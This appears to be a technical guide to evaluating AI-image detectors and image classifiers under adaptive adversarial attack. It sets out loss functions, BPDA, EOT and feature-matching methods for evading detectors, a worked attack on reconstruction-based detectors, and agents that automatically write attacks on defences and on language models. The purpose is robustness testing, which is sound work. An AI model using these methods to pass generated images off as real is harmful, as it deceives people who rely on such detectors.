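The limited-knowledge test gives Kerckhoffs' principle practical support, because keeping the model's weights and training data secret made little difference. The defence retrains the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, gave one half to a simulated attacker, and trained the defended model on the other. Images computed against the attacker's own copy fooled the real model 98% of the time, and the defence raised the required change by only 4%.

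Secrecy about the design itself is harder to evaluate, because a tester can't measure how long it will last. Many AI-image detectors come with a paper and public code, so their designs are already known. For a closed commercial service, assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge probably overstates the immediate risk. Testers can report results for both limited and perfect knowledge, but only the perfect-knowledge result stays valid after a leak.

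### One loss for the classifier and the detector

A perfect-knowledge attacker has to make the classifier give a wrong answer and make the detector accept the image, all with one small change. Carlini and Wagner started from their own attack, which searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original x. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The loss ℓ shrinks as the score for t rises above the scores for the other classes, and κ sets how far above them it has to be. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by trial.

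To include a detector, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class. If the classifier has N classes with raw scores Z_F, and the detector's raw score Z_D is positive for images it flags, the combined model G has these scores:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes,

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class.

Suppose the ordinary scores are 4, 9 and 2. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets (1 + 0.5) × 9 = 13.5, the highest score, so G labels the image "adversarial". If the attacker lowers the detector's score to −0.5, the extra class gets only 4.5, and G picks the class that scored 9. An ordinary attack on G, aimed at class t, therefore produces images that the classifier labels as t and the detector accepts.

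Multiplying by the largest ordinary score keeps the extra class's score on a similar scale to the others. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude, any single value of c would make the search either barely move the image or distort it far more than necessary.

Against a detector that is a separate neural network, the attack on G succeeded every time on MNIST, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the detector that reads inner layers, the distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes were still invisible.

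The same method failed against a detector based on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. The detector runs the classifier many times with different parts switched off and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images after an attack on the corresponding G. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to bad scaling, which arises because the detector computes variation from probabilities rather than raw scores.

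Carlini and Wagner then dropped G and wrote a different loss. They fixed several versions of the classifier, each with different parts switched off, and minimised the sum of the ordinary losses over all of them. An image that fools every fixed version will usually fool the random ones too, so their answers agree and the detector finds no variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at their first attempt, they would have concluded that dropout stops most adaptive attacks.

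Dropout still made the attack harder. The required distance on CIFAR-10 grew about fivefold, to 1.1, although people could not see the change to the images. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

### Why the other detectors failed

Some of the ten detectors relied on a quirk of the test data. One used principal component analysis, which represents an image as a weighted sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training set. On MNIST, adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns mostly describe the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly 0 in the original digits and slightly above 0 after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. RAID's matched file compression guards against a similar shortcut in AI-image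 detection.

Another detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time, so the detector was ineffective there. It did better on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner added a second loss term that penalised untypical features. Their attack succeeded, but the average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change.

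The simplest defence blurred each image by averaging over 3 × 3 squares of pixels. It removed 80% of the adversarial examples that barely crossed the decision boundary. But a blur is mathematically the same as one more convolutional layer, so Carlini and Wagner added it to the front of the network and attacked the combined network. Fooling it took no larger a change to the image than fooling the undefended network.

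Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against a perfect-knowledge attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The dropout case shows that a defence can appear to work or fail depending on which loss the attacker chooses.

### Thirteen defences that came with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of published defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences using techniques that were already well known.

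The table shows six of them, all on CIFAR-10. Accuracy here means the share of attacked images that the defended model still handles correctly.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy after the new attack | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over many noisy copies |
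| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 48.4% | 0% | Larger steps, more rounds, restarts, another search method |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 (about 8/255) | 57% | under 5% | Removed numerically unstable operations |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Averaged over the defence's random choices |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients within each step |
| One detector per class | 8/255 | 30% | 11% | Aimed at one wrong class at a time |

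Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the original tests had been adequate, not to reduce every defence to zero accuracy, and some defences stayed above zero. Mixup inference ended at 43.9%, but the underlying model scores 42.5% without it, so the defence added almost nothing. Adding k-winners-take-all to adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it, made the model weaker than adversarial training alone.

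### The procedure, step by step

To study each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read its paper for reasons its test might have missed a weakness, then read the source code, which they often found more informative than the theory. The error-correcting defence, for example, uses several networks whose answers form a code for the class. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% at a budget of half the pixel range. An attacker with that budget can turn any image grey, which leaves a ten-class model guessing, so something in the defence had to be breaking the attack's search. The source code contained a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients unstable. Removing the chain and using a better-behaved loss brought the accuracy below 20% at the much smaller budget in the table. Aiming the attack at each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts each, brought it under 5%.

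A defence with many parts is hard to attack as a whole, because the attacker has to balance all of them in one loss. It can be easier to attack only the part the defence most depends on. One of the thirteen defences combines three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a final check for unusual class scores. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%, and only 10% of the successful images on CIFAR-10 failed the final check.

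**The loss should match the attack's goal.** Otherwise, it can rise while the attack gets no closer to succeeding. The defence with one detector per class accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high score. One version predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers tested this version with an attack whose loss was the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attacker could increase that loss by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, pushed the prediction to it, and raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. This version's accuracy fell from 55% to 37% at a 5% false positive rate.

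Tramèr and colleagues broke the diverse ensemble by optimising more thoroughly, without a new loss. Its developers had run PGD for ten rounds. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 rounds cut it to 20% and 250 rounds to 10%, after which more rounds made no difference. Starting three times from different random points cut it to 7%. For the remaining images, they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating that attack a few times brought the accuracy to 0%.

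**Revising the attack after each failure.** The defence in The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and flags the image if its class scores shift too much. The paper reports that it detected 71.4% of attacked images at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave an image in one of two unnatural states. Searches for the smallest change leave it so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the predicted class, while PGD makes the model far more confident than it is about ordinary images. To avoid detection, an attack has to produce an image between these two extremes.

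They achieved this with feature matching. They picked an ordinary image x* from another class and changed the attacked image x′ until the model's raw scores for it, z(x′), resembled z(x*), by minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖₂². The detector still caught 10–17% of the images, depending on the version of the defence. They then averaged this loss over the random noise, and the detection rate dropped to 0%, below the detector's false positive rate on ordinary images.

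Feature matching suits defences that flag unusual inputs, because any statistic computed from the matched features will look ordinary. This should also work against AI-image detectors. An attacker could push the internal features of a generated picture towards those of a particular photograph, rather than just pushing the final score towards "real".

Tramèr and colleagues also used simpler attacks than the ones they replaced. One defence accepts an image only if the model's answer is stable under noise and an attack could still change that answer within a few steps. Its developers had tried to evade it with a four-term loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections. A simple attack is also easier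 to fix when it fails, because there are fewer possible causes.

### Steps without a usable gradient

Some defences include a step that deprives PGD of a useful gradient. Suppose a detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before scoring. A value of 120 stays at 120 if the attacker moves it by 1, 2 or 3, so the gradient is zero, although raising it by 5 would change the rounded value to 128.

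The usual remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from the work of Athalye and colleagues on obfuscated gradients. Write the detector as f(x) = s(p(x)), where p is the rounding step and s is everything after it. The attacker chooses a smooth function g that behaves roughly like p. The attack runs the real p when it computes the detector's answer and uses g only when it computes the gradient:

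∇f(x) ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇s(p(x)).

J_g(x) describes how the output of g changes with each input value. For rounding, the attacker can set g(x) = x, since the rounded image is close to the original. J_g then drops out of the formula, and the attacker uses the gradient of s at the rounded image as the gradient for the original image.

BPDA depends on g being a good stand-in for the step it replaces. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA on arbitrary steps that have no gradient, such as a check that counts how many rounds an attack needs. For these steps, an attacker can search without gradients, using only the detector's scores or final decisions.

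### Defences that use randomness

Some defences crop, mask or mix images at random, so the same picture gets a slightly different score each time. A gradient computed for one random draw may point in a useless direction for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ of the defence's random choices:

∇E_r[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f_{rᵢ}(x).

The left side is the gradient of the detector's average score, which the attacker wants to change. Each PGD step now takes n gradient computations rather than one, so the attack takes about n times as much computation.

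An attack on ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image, needs both techniques. BPDA alone left the model with 35% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged each gradient over 40 random masks, accuracy dropped to 15%.

The averaging has to happen within each attack step. The evaluation of mixup inference, a defence that blends each input with other randomly chosen images, instead ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations. If each of those attacks fails, their average will probably fail too. EOT also won't make an attack succeed if it optimises the wrong objective. The Odds are Odd used EOT with a standard PGD loss and still reported a low attack success rate.

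Averaging can help even against a defence with no randomness. K-winners-take-all sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so the model's output jumps as the input changes. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and produced the 0.16% in the table.

Randomness can even make an attack easier. The defence with three networks and four scoring terms misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time because its answers varied so much. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly only has to keep doing so until the defence misclassifies it.

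### Whether a program can write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively. They argued that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also had evidence from AutoAttack, an automated tool that other researchers had run on four of the same thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two defences that the hand-made attacks broke completely, and it can't directly handle defences that reject suspicious inputs.

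The argument works against any procedure fixed in advance. It is weaker against a program that reads the code of a new defence and writes a new attack for it, since a developer can't design around an attack that doesn't exist yet. Whether such a program can match a skilled researcher has to be tested, and Carlini and Tramèr, two of the researchers who had made the claim, later helped build a test.

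*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and adds 24 cleaned-up versions from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images drops below half its accuracy on clean images. The agent first runs the defended model, then makes it differentiable, takes a single gradient step to check that the direction is useful, and finally extends this to a full PGD attack.

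An agent using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75%. It did far worse on the 51 real defences, though the paper reports the result inconsistently, as 9 in a figure caption, 6 in the main text and 13% in the abstract. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 real defences but only 13 exercises.

Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures were in software engineering. It got a working version of the model for 31 of the 51 real defences and a differentiable one for 22. The single-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. An agent's failure to break a defence isn't evidence that the defence is robust if the agent couldn't run the code.

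Even a perfect attacker might not halve the accuracy of all 51 real defences, because they include plain adversarial training, which gives partial robustness. On the other hand, the results could overstate the agent's ability, because researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences and the language models may have seen them in training. Carlini, Rando and colleagues checked this by giving the agent the published attack paper, and its success rate hardly improved.

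The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Claude Opus 4 scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but more than twice as high on the real defences.

Agents have since gone beyond applying known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote and tested white-box attack algorithms against language models. The resulting algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods compared and also worked on other models. The paper presents this as a step towards automated adaptive testing and a lower bound on what such agents can do. However, inventing a better general algorithm for attacking language models is a different task from finding the weak part of a particular image defence.

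The *AutoAdvExBench* scores come from models that are now more than a year old, and coding agents have since improved greatly at the kind of work that held those models back. The 37% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what agents can do in late 2026. It shows that people don't have to design every adaptive attack by hand, but not that an agent can find a defence's worst case, because the benchmark only requires an attack to halve accuracy.

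An agent is a cheap way to start attacking an AI-image detector, since running the 2025 agents cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence. If the agent finds images within the perturbation budget that fool the detector, anyone can verify the result by scoring those images. If it finds none, the tester should check which of the four steps it reached, fix the obstacle by hand, and continue the attack from there.

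## A worked adaptive attack on detectors that measure reconstruction error

Most adaptive attacks on image models start from a trained classifier's gradient, but some AI-image detectors have no trained classifier. Demchenko and colleagues attacked three of these training-free detectors in August 2026. Their attack makes generated images harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct, so it targets the principle the detectors share rather than any one detector.

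### Why generated images are easier to rebuild

Stable Diffusion, Flux and Midjourney are latent diffusion models, the design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced. Their autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses an image x into a small grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder D, which turns a latent back into an image. To make a new image, the diffusion model starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise step by step, and then D turns the result into pixels.

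A typical autoencoder shrinks each side of the image eightfold and keeps four values per position, so a 512 × 512 colour image goes from 786,432 values to 16,384. A generated picture came out of the decoder, so at least one latent reproduces it, and the encoder usually finds a latent close to that one. A photograph need not have such a latent, and its fine detail rarely survives encoding and decoding.

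*AEROBLADE*, the earliest of the three detectors, uses the rebuilding error itself as its score:

Δ_AEROBLADE(x) = d( x, AE(x) ), where AE(x) = D(E(x)).

The distance d is LPIPS, and a low value suggests that the image was generated. If the defender doesn't know which generator to expect, the detector tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error. In the original tests on seven generators, *AEROBLADE* detected at least 96% of the fakes from each generator at a 5% false positive rate. Three of the seven were versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder isn't public.

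Plain images are easy to rebuild whether they are real or not, so AEROBLADE tends to mistake photographs with simple backgrounds for fakes. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HFI*, correct for this by subtracting the error on a slightly blurred copy, F(x):

Δ_HFI(x) = d( x, AE(x) ) − d( F(x), AE(F(x)) ).

Suppose a photograph of a pumpkin against a black wall and a generated street scene both have a reconstruction error of 0.020. Blurring removes detail that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild, so the photograph's error falls to 0.005, while the street scene's falls only to 0.015. The HFI score is the drop in error, which separates the photograph (0.015) from the street scene (0.005). On a benchmark with eight generators, using this score instead of the raw error raised the mean AUROC from 0.928 to 0.959 with Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder.

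The newest detector, RDD, comes from Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*. It multiplies two scores:

S_image(x) = Δ_HFI(x) − 0.5 · Δ_HFI(R(x)),

S_latent(z) = f(R(z)) − f(z),

Δ_RDD(x) = S_image(x) × S_latent(E(x))².

R is a 90-degree rotation. It makes a generated image harder to reconstruct but has little effect on the reconstruction of a photograph, so the subtraction in S_image widens the gap between the two.

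S_latent uses the diffusion model instead of the autoencoder. The detector adds a little noise to the latent z, and f(z) measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise. The model was trained on latents of real images, so f should be low for similar latents and high for others. The rotated latent R(z) has the same size as z but is unlike the training latents. If z is also unlike them, f(z) and f(R(z)) are similar and S_latent is low, which again suggests a generated image.

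The two scores detect different kinds of fakes. On the benchmark of mainly latent diffusion models, S_image alone had an AUROC of 0.969 and S_latent alone had 0.667. On bedroom pictures mostly from generators without an autoencoder of this kind, S_image had 0.464 and S_latent had 0.963.

### Two losses aimed at the rebuilding step

PGD needs a loss, and these detectors have no classifier to supply one. But the autoencoder and LPIPS are differentiable, and the attacker only needs a generated image to rebuild badly. Demchenko and colleagues therefore ran PGD on two losses that measure how badly it rebuilds, with η as the perturbation:

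L_latent(x, η) = ‖ E(x) − E(x + η) ‖₂,

L_pixel(x, η) = LPIPS( x + η, AE(x + η) ).

L_latent disrupts the compression by moving the altered image's latent as far as possible from the original's, in the hope that the new latent lies outside the range the decoder handles well. The loss doesn't include the decoder, so minimizing or maximizing it may not raise the reconstruction error. L_pixel increases the difference between an image and its reconstruction, and is essentially AEROBLADE's score for a single autoencoder.

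Tramèr and colleagues set the standard that an attack should cover the full defence with a loss that tracks the attack's success. L_pixel meets this standard for AEROBLADE with one autoencoder. It is only partly adaptive for HFI and RDD because it leaves out the blurred and rotated copies.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fragile Reconstruction* that a forger has an advantage in making a generated image look real. This means raising the image's reconstruction error, which has no upper limit, whereas making a photograph look generated means lowering its error, which can't go below zero.

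### The design

The test used 300 synthetic images from Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, and 100 real photographs from a collection of high-quality camera images. The synthetic images show similar scenes to the photographs, so the detectors couldn't use subject matter to tell them apart. Demchenko and colleagues altered only the synthetic images.

Each attack ran for 20 steps from a random starting point, at budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. The step size was a tenth of the budget, so 20 steps could move a pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. The attacker computed the images without using any of the detectors, and all three detectors then scored the same images. Each detector used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, separately and together.

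The version of RDD in the main results differs from the published one in two ways. It uses only S_image, because all the fakes came from latent diffusion models. It also takes the smallest S_image over the autoencoders, whereas Choi and colleagues average them in the RDD paper.

With 100 real images and 100 fakes, chance alone can shift a measured AUROC of 0.5 by about 0.08 in either direction, and every comparison uses the same 100 photographs. That is enough data to show a collapse in performance, but not to rank detectors with similar curves.

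### Results by budget

All three detectors generally fell to an AUROC of 0.5 or lower at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. RAID's smallest budget is at least twice as large.

L_pixel lowered the detectors' AUROC more than L_latent did. AEROBLADE's AUROC fell steadily under both losses. But under L_latent, HFI's AUROC with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder levelled off at about 0.4 after 4/255 and then rose slightly, and RDD behaved similarly. This recovery suggests that the attack was weak, probably because L_latent is a poor proxy for the HFI and RDD scores.

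RDD kept the highest AUROC when it used all the autoencoders together, and Demchenko and colleagues rank it as the most robust, followed by HFI. Its lead was slight, and implementation choices alone can produce differences of that size. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed only the network inside LPIPS in an AEROBLADE-style detector, and its AUROC on unattacked images rose from 0.740 to 0.825.

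Jiang and colleagues tested the same weakness on a larger scale, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of four generators. They attacked AEROBLADE and two detectors that train a classifier on reconstruction errors, altering both real and generated images over 100 steps. At 8/255, the accuracy of all the detectors fell to nearly 0%. At 1/255, AEROBLADE still classified about 20% of images correctly. Random noise at 8/255 sometimes did far less harm. On Flux images, the two trained detectors kept accuracies of about 85% and 75%.

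### Transfer between autoencoders

The attacker may not know which autoencoders the defender uses. If the defender lacks the autoencoder that made the picture, the picture may pass without any perturbation. If one of the defender's other autoencoders rebuilds the picture well enough to expose it, the attack has to transfer to that autoencoder.

Images computed against one autoencoder also lowered the AUROC of all three detectors when the detectors used the others, and L_pixel transferred better than L_latent. AUROC usually fell most when the attacker and the detector used the same autoencoder. Detectors that relied only on Stable Diffusion 2 were the most robust, whichever autoencoder the attacker targeted.

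Even without an attack, a detector that combined several autoencoders sometimes did worse than the best single one. Demchenko and colleagues suggest that this is because newer autoencoders rebuild all images more accurately. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, reports that raising the number of values per latent position from 4 to 16 improved the SSIM of rebuilt images from 0.75 to 0.86. If one autoencoder in the set rebuilds photographs well, taking the smallest error gives those photographs low scores too.

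The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's distance measure either. Replacing LPIPS in L_pixel with the mean squared difference between pixels weakened the attack considerably, but it still worked on AEROBLADE, and on HFI and RDD in every configuration except those that used only Stable Diffusion 2.

### Image quality, JPEG and blur

Demchenko and colleagues measured how much the attack changed the look of Midjourney images when they used the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder to alter them. At 3/255, attacks with either loss lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 or just below. The altered images had an LPIPS of about 0.24 with L_latent and 0.38 with L_pixel, while SSIM stayed near 0.96 with both.

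An LPIPS of 0.38 is close to the average for RAID's images at 32/255, but the SSIM is far higher than RAID's 0.47, which indicates less distortion. This gap is probably partly because L_pixel's gradients pass through the LPIPS network, so the attack finds patterns to which that network is unusually sensitive. Demchenko and colleagues call the L_latent images reasonably imperceptible and the L_pixel changes more apparent, but they didn't ask people to compare the images.

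They also applied JPEG compression and blur to the real and altered images before scoring them. Light compression, at quality 90, slightly improved detection of the attacked images because it damaged some of the perturbation. Stronger compression cancelled this gain by removing fine detail that the detectors need. The attack still worked after both kinds of processing.

A small gain after compression needs checking. In Zhou and Wang's benchmark, the real images had already been JPEG-compressed and the fakes had not, which partly explains why one detector appeared to improve under compression. That difference is less likely to explain the gain at quality 90, because the same processing lowered the detectors' scores on unattacked images.

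### The score that improved as the attack grew stronger

Demchenko and colleagues tested the full RDD score, which includes S_latent, in a separate experiment on 100 Midjourney images. Both the attack and the detector used Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. At small budgets, S_latent had an AUROC near 0.5 because Stable Diffusion 2's diffusion model handled the real and the Midjourney images about equally well. Its AUROC rose as the perturbation grew, so the full RDD score resisted the attack better than S_image alone. The advantage was clear against L_latent and much smaller against L_pixel.

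This happens because the two halves of RDD treat unfamiliar images in opposite ways. S_image classifies an image that reconstructs badly as real, while S_latent classifies an image as generated if its latent is unfamiliar to the diffusion model. L_latent pushes the latent as far as possible from its starting point, and a strong push moves it outside the range familiar to the diffusion model. The change that makes the fake look real to S_image therefore also lets S_latent detect it.

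Invented numbers show how this affects the product, where a lower RDD score means that an image is more likely to be generated:

| Image | S_image | S_latent | RDD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Unaltered fake | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Fake, attack on rebuilding only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Fake, attack that also preserves S_latent | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the attack defeats S_image but makes the fake easier to detect overall. In the fourth row, the detector classifies the fake as real.

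Demchenko and colleagues didn't try to produce the fourth row. Neither of their losses contains S_latent, so the attacker had no knowledge of that part of the defence. The rising curve shows that large, careless changes to the latent are easy to detect, but not that every change that defeats S_image must be large and careless.

Two details of the experiment somewhat favor an attacker. S_latent started near 0.5 on clean Midjourney images, so the attacker only has to avoid making the fakes look less familiar to the diffusion model, not make them look more familiar. S_latent also gave much less protection against L_pixel, even though that loss wasn't designed to evade it. This suggests that an image can reconstruct poorly without its latent moving far from the familiar range.

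### What a fully adaptive test would add

A fully adaptive attack on RDD would optimise the whole score. One suitable loss to maximise is

L_full(x, η) = S_image(x + η) − c · max( 0, m − S_latent(E(x + η)) ),

where m is the typical S_latent of real photographs and c sets how strongly the attack protects it. The second term is zero as long as the fake's latent looks as familiar as a photograph's, and it grows when the attack pushes S_latent below that level. Real photographs already combine a high S_image with a high S_latent, so images that satisfy both conditions exist. The open question is whether one lies within a few levels per pixel value of a given fake.

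The attack needs more computation for S_image and S_latent than for L_pixel. S_image requires four passes through the autoencoder: one each for the image, a blurred copy, a rotated copy, and a copy that is both blurred and rotated. S_latent depends on random noise, so each step has to average the gradient over several draws. If the detector combines several autoencoders, the attack has to raise the error for all of them, because the detector uses the smallest error and one accurate reconstruction is enough to flag the image as fake.

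The tester should also run more than 20 steps, restart from several random points and try several values of c. At each budget, the attack should start from the best perturbation it found at the next smaller budget. If RDD's AUROC still rose with the budget after these changes, the search would be failing.

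## Checking whether a good score means a robust detector or a weak attack

If a detector keeps a high score under attack, either no damaging change exists within the budget, or one exists and the attack missed it. The score alone can't separate these explanations. A tester can run several attacks and compare the results, because some patterns can't occur when an attack works well. Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommend much the same comparisons. These comparisons work because giving an attacker more options can't make the best possible attack worse, since the attacker doesn't have to use them.

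### Five checks

Any change allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so a detector's score should not rise with the perturbation budget. A rise points to a weak attack, as with the texture-based DTS-Det, whose score rises at RAID's largest level. A flat curve is also suspicious, because a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful.

**A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack.** A white-box attacker can run transfer attacks too, so if transferred images do more damage, the detector's gradients are probably misleading the white-box attack. For example, one entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers trained to withstand attacks, adds a block that solves a differential equation to an existing robust network. The combined model kept 71.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which had full access to it. Accuracy fell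 to 64.20% when the evaluation also included images computed against the existing network.

**The attack must beat random noise.** PGD uses the gradient to choose its direction, so it should find every weakness that random guessing finds. To check this, the tester tries many random changes to each image and keeps the most damaging one, a search that RAID's noise control doesn't do. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 tries per image. If any of them fools the detector on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs fixing.

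**Giving the attack more steps and restarts should change the result little.** The perturbation budget limits changes to the image, not the attacker's computing time, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't become more successful, and using at least ten random starting points. At 8/255, white-box attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, although one defence required a million. A single-step attack that beats PGD is another bad sign, because it usually means that PGD got stuck.

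One RobustBench entry that uses k-winners-take-all had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. An extra restart of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 7.40%.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should drive the detector's AUROC almost to 0, because it can replace every fake with the one real photograph that the detector rates most likely to be real. If 1,000 real photographs all have different scores, each fake then ties with one of them and is rated more likely to be real than the other 999. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the AUROC is 0.0005. If an unlimited attack leaves the AUROC well above 0, the attack is faulty.

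### A worked example

The table shows invented AUROCs for an AI-image detector with a clean AUROC of 0.95. The attacker alters only the fakes.

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, worst of 10,000 tries per image | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Transfer from other detectors | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| PGD with full access, 20 steps | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| PGD with full access, 40 steps | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

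Suppose that an unlimited PGD attack also brings the AUROC to 0.00.

PGD passes three of the checks. It beats random noise at every budget, doubling the steps changes the AUROC by only 0.01, and the unlimited attack succeeds. But PGD fails the budget check because its AUROC rises from 0.52 to 0.58 between 16/255 and 32/255. It also fails the access check because the transfer attack lowers the AUROC to 0.43 at 32/255 without the detector's weights.

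The full table shows that the detector's AUROC at 32/255, the strongest level, is at most 0.43. A paper that printed only the 20-step row could say that the detector stays above chance there. The figures at 8/255 and 16/255 are doubtful too, because the same attack produced them. Doubling the steps didn't reveal the problem, probably because the search was stuck.

The tester could restart PGD from the transferred images and from the best images at 16/255. The results of all the attacks should then be combined image by image. Suppose PGD lowers the score of fake A to 0.2 and leaves fake B at 0.8, while the transfer attack leaves A at 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, each attack gets one fake past the detector, but an attacker who keeps the lower-scoring version of each image gets both through. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend finding the most damaging attack for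 each image before averaging over images.

Software can run some of these comparisons. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model before the main attacks start, using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. Its noise setting uses only 10 samples, so the screen is quick but does not replace the search described above.

An attack can pass every check and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it.

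### Planting an adversarial example

The five checks look for signs that an attack has failed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack directly. They change the defended model so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack on the changed model. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

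Most neural classifiers consist of a large network that turns an image into a list of features, followed by a final linear layer that turns the features into class scores. The test leaves the feature network alone, because any property of the defence that confuses an attack is likely to be there, and replaces only the last layer. For each test image x, it works like this:

1. Draw many random images close to x, well inside the budget ε. Call x and these images the inner group.
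2. Draw one or a few random images at a distance of exactly ε from x. These are the planted images.
3. Run all of them through the feature network, and train a new final layer to separate the inner group from the planted images. If the new layer can't do this perfectly, skip x.
4. Attack the new two-class model, starting from x and using the same method as the original evaluation.

The new model puts x in the inner class and the planted image in the other class, so the planted image is an adversarial example for x. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within ε of x that gets the other label, whether or not it is the planted one. The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

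They also run a random attack that tries about as many images as the real attack. If random guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to be informative. The tester can make it harder by adding more inner images or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image, but a good attack could fail an extremely hard test. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if it reaches that success rate at some setting and does much better than random guessing.

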